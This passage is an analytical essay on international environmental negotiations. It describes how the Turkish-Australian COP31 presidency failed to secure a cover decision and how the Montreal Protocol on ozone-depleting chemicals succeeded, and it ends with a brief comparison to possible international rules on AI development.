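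Under the deal, set out in the UNFCCC's *Türkiye-Australia Partnership Modalities* (2025), Turkey got the venue and the formal presidency. The Turkish conference president would delegate the talks to an Australian "President of Negotiations" with "exclusive authority" over them. Australia would prepare the draft texts and choose the co-facilitators for each subject. If the two countries disagreed, they would consult until both were satisfied, since nobody had the power to decide for them.

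Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, took the job and said it meant "all the powers of the COP presidency", according to E&E News' *Turkey to host 2026 climate summit, in defeat for Australia*. But Turkey's environment minister, Murat Kurum, would still preside when the full conference met to adopt decisions.

Bowen's main aim was a "cover decision", an overall political statement that usually accompanies the more technical texts. He published a first draft unusually early, on 16 November, to leave time for what he called "a very genuine and meaningful negotiation" (UNFCCC's *Transcript of COP31 press conference with COP31 President of Negotiations* (2026)). His team had worked through more than 500 pages of submissions over a weekend.

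The process then went wrong, according to *How Chris Bowen blew his global climate moment* (Heath, Karp and colleagues, 2026). Many negotiators thought the first draft was unrealistic. After a second draft on Thursday the 19th, they saw only fragments until shortly after midnight on Sunday, when the conference was already more than a day late. Bowen's team went back and forth between delegations without bringing them together.

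The divided leadership added to the confusion. Turkey badly wanted a target for electricity to supply 35 percent of the world's final energy use by 2035, and was willing to make concessions on other issues to get it. Delegations also had two presidencies to lobby. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report from unnamed sources that developing countries complained to the Australians and then to the Turks, and that one frustrated negotiator suggested Turkey should take over. Turkey became more prominent in the last 24 hours of the talks.

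Kurum handled the final session badly. He let the EU speak against the pact, then interrupted Ghana's environment minister about a minute into a statement on behalf of the 54 countries of the African Group, according to The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026). When the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, came over to advise Kurum, a live microphone picked up Kurum telling him to take his seat. In the end, a vice-president from Azerbaijan announced from the chair that there was no consensus (Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2026)).

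At least 32 countries, including the EU and Britain, rejected the pact, mainly because it didn't mention fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026). Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had resisted any mention. The African Group was more concerned that rich countries had promised too little money, but was prepared to accept the texts. About 130 countries had signed a letter asking for the reference to fossil fuels, but they had not walked out, as some reports claimed. Signing was easy, and far fewer countries were willing to block a decision over the issue.

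The conference still finished much of its ordinary work. By the presidency's count, governments agreed on 36 agenda items, including climate finance, adaptation and help for workers in declining industries (Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes several of the results as limited or procedural. Around 80 countries voluntarily signed up to the electricity target. Talks failed on cutting emissions faster and on what national climate plans should contain, and both topics will return to the agenda next year.

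Bowen called the dispute over fossil fuels "unbridgeable", and Lowy Institute's *COP31* also attributes the outcome mainly to a harsher political climate. No chair would have succeeded if neither side could move, but both had moved before. Oil producers accepted a call for "transitioning away from fossil fuels" in Dubai in 2023, and the EU accepted a decision without those words in Belém in 2025. The chair in Dubai, Sultan Al Jaber, also ran Abu Dhabi's national oil company. Campaigners considered this a scandalous conflict of interest, but it may have helped him reassure oil producers.

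Some diplomats in Antalya thought they could have settled their differences with more time. I suspect better management would have improved the odds somewhat, but a deal would still have been unlikely because the EU had come ready to refuse. Bowen could also have asked for less. Pardikar (2026), in *Counterpoint*, thinks the mistake was concentrating on a cover decision at all. According to Chatterjee and Kung, one developing country suggested that the presidency issue a declaration in its own name, as the co-chairs of the UN's AI Dialogue do. That would have committed nobody but avoided a very public failure.

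### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. Every UN member has joined it, and countries have almost entirely stopped making the chemicals it first covered.

Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian microbiologist who ran the UN Environment Programme, deserves a good deal of the credit for the 1987 Montreal Protocol. He met small groups of chief negotiators in private and offered his own compromise figures, which governments could accept without giving in to a rival. But he also ran the agency in 1985, when talks in Vienna produced a convention with no limits on CFCs. In those talks, the United States and the European Community each proposed the rule that would require the least change at home. The United States wanted other countries to ban CFC spray cans, as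 it already had, and the Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which its companies were nowhere near using up.

Two things changed before Montreal. In May 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986, American CFC producers, including DuPont, the world's largest, publicly backed international limits. They expected the US government to regulate CFCs anyway, and did not want to face rules that their foreign competitors escaped. DuPont had also researched substitutes in the 1970s, so it knew it could probably make them if customers had to pay more.

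The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, was a career diplomat with a mandate to seek cuts in CFCs of up to 95 percent. Some of Ronald Reagan's officials tried to weaken the mandate in 1987, and the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. Reagan kept the mandate. The final text required industrial countries to halve CFCs by 1999, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0.

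The halving went much further than the freeze some Europeans had preferred, probably in large part because of Benedick and Tolba. Benedick's book *Ozone Diplomacy*, the best-known account of the talks, gives diplomacy a large role. It is a valuable record, but he was hardly a neutral judge.

The case that the Montreal Protocol offered clear gains is very strong. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. Even if no other country had acted, the same cuts would have been worth about $1.4 trillion to the United States. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares these figures with an estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring $12 billion in benefits. The Kyoto estimate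 now looks far too low on climate damage, but it helps explain why the Senate voted so differently. A country that gains from acting alone has little reason to cheat, and its negotiator needs few concessions from others.

Cheap substitutes are a less complete explanation, because many weren't available, or weren't cheap, in 1987. DuPont didn't promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, after the treaty was signed and another scientific report came out. The treaty helped create a market for alternatives. For example, the Canadian company Northern Telecom spent about $1 million replacing a CFC solvent in its factories and saved about $4 million.

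The parties to the Montreal Protocol set up expert panels to review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. Many members of the technology panels were engineers from companies that used CFCs, and they could judge from experience how soon each industry could do without the chemicals. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives these panels much of the credit for how fast the rules tightened. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought their date forward to 1996.

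The negotiators had made the treaty easy to tighten. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, and the new limits bind every party without another round of ratification. The negotiators also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In 1990 they created a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Less capable negotiators might still have produced a treaty in 1987, given how much the United States stood to gain, but it could easily have stopped at a 50 percent cut in CFCs.

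Some of this could carry over to AI. Developers that face strict rules at home have the same reason DuPont had to want foreign rivals bound by the same rules, and engineers from several companies could advise governments on which safety measures are practical. But DuPont could sell its customers another chemical, while a company that agreed to stop training more powerful models would have nothing comparable to sell. Its government would therefore need a better reason to sign than American officials needed in Montreal.
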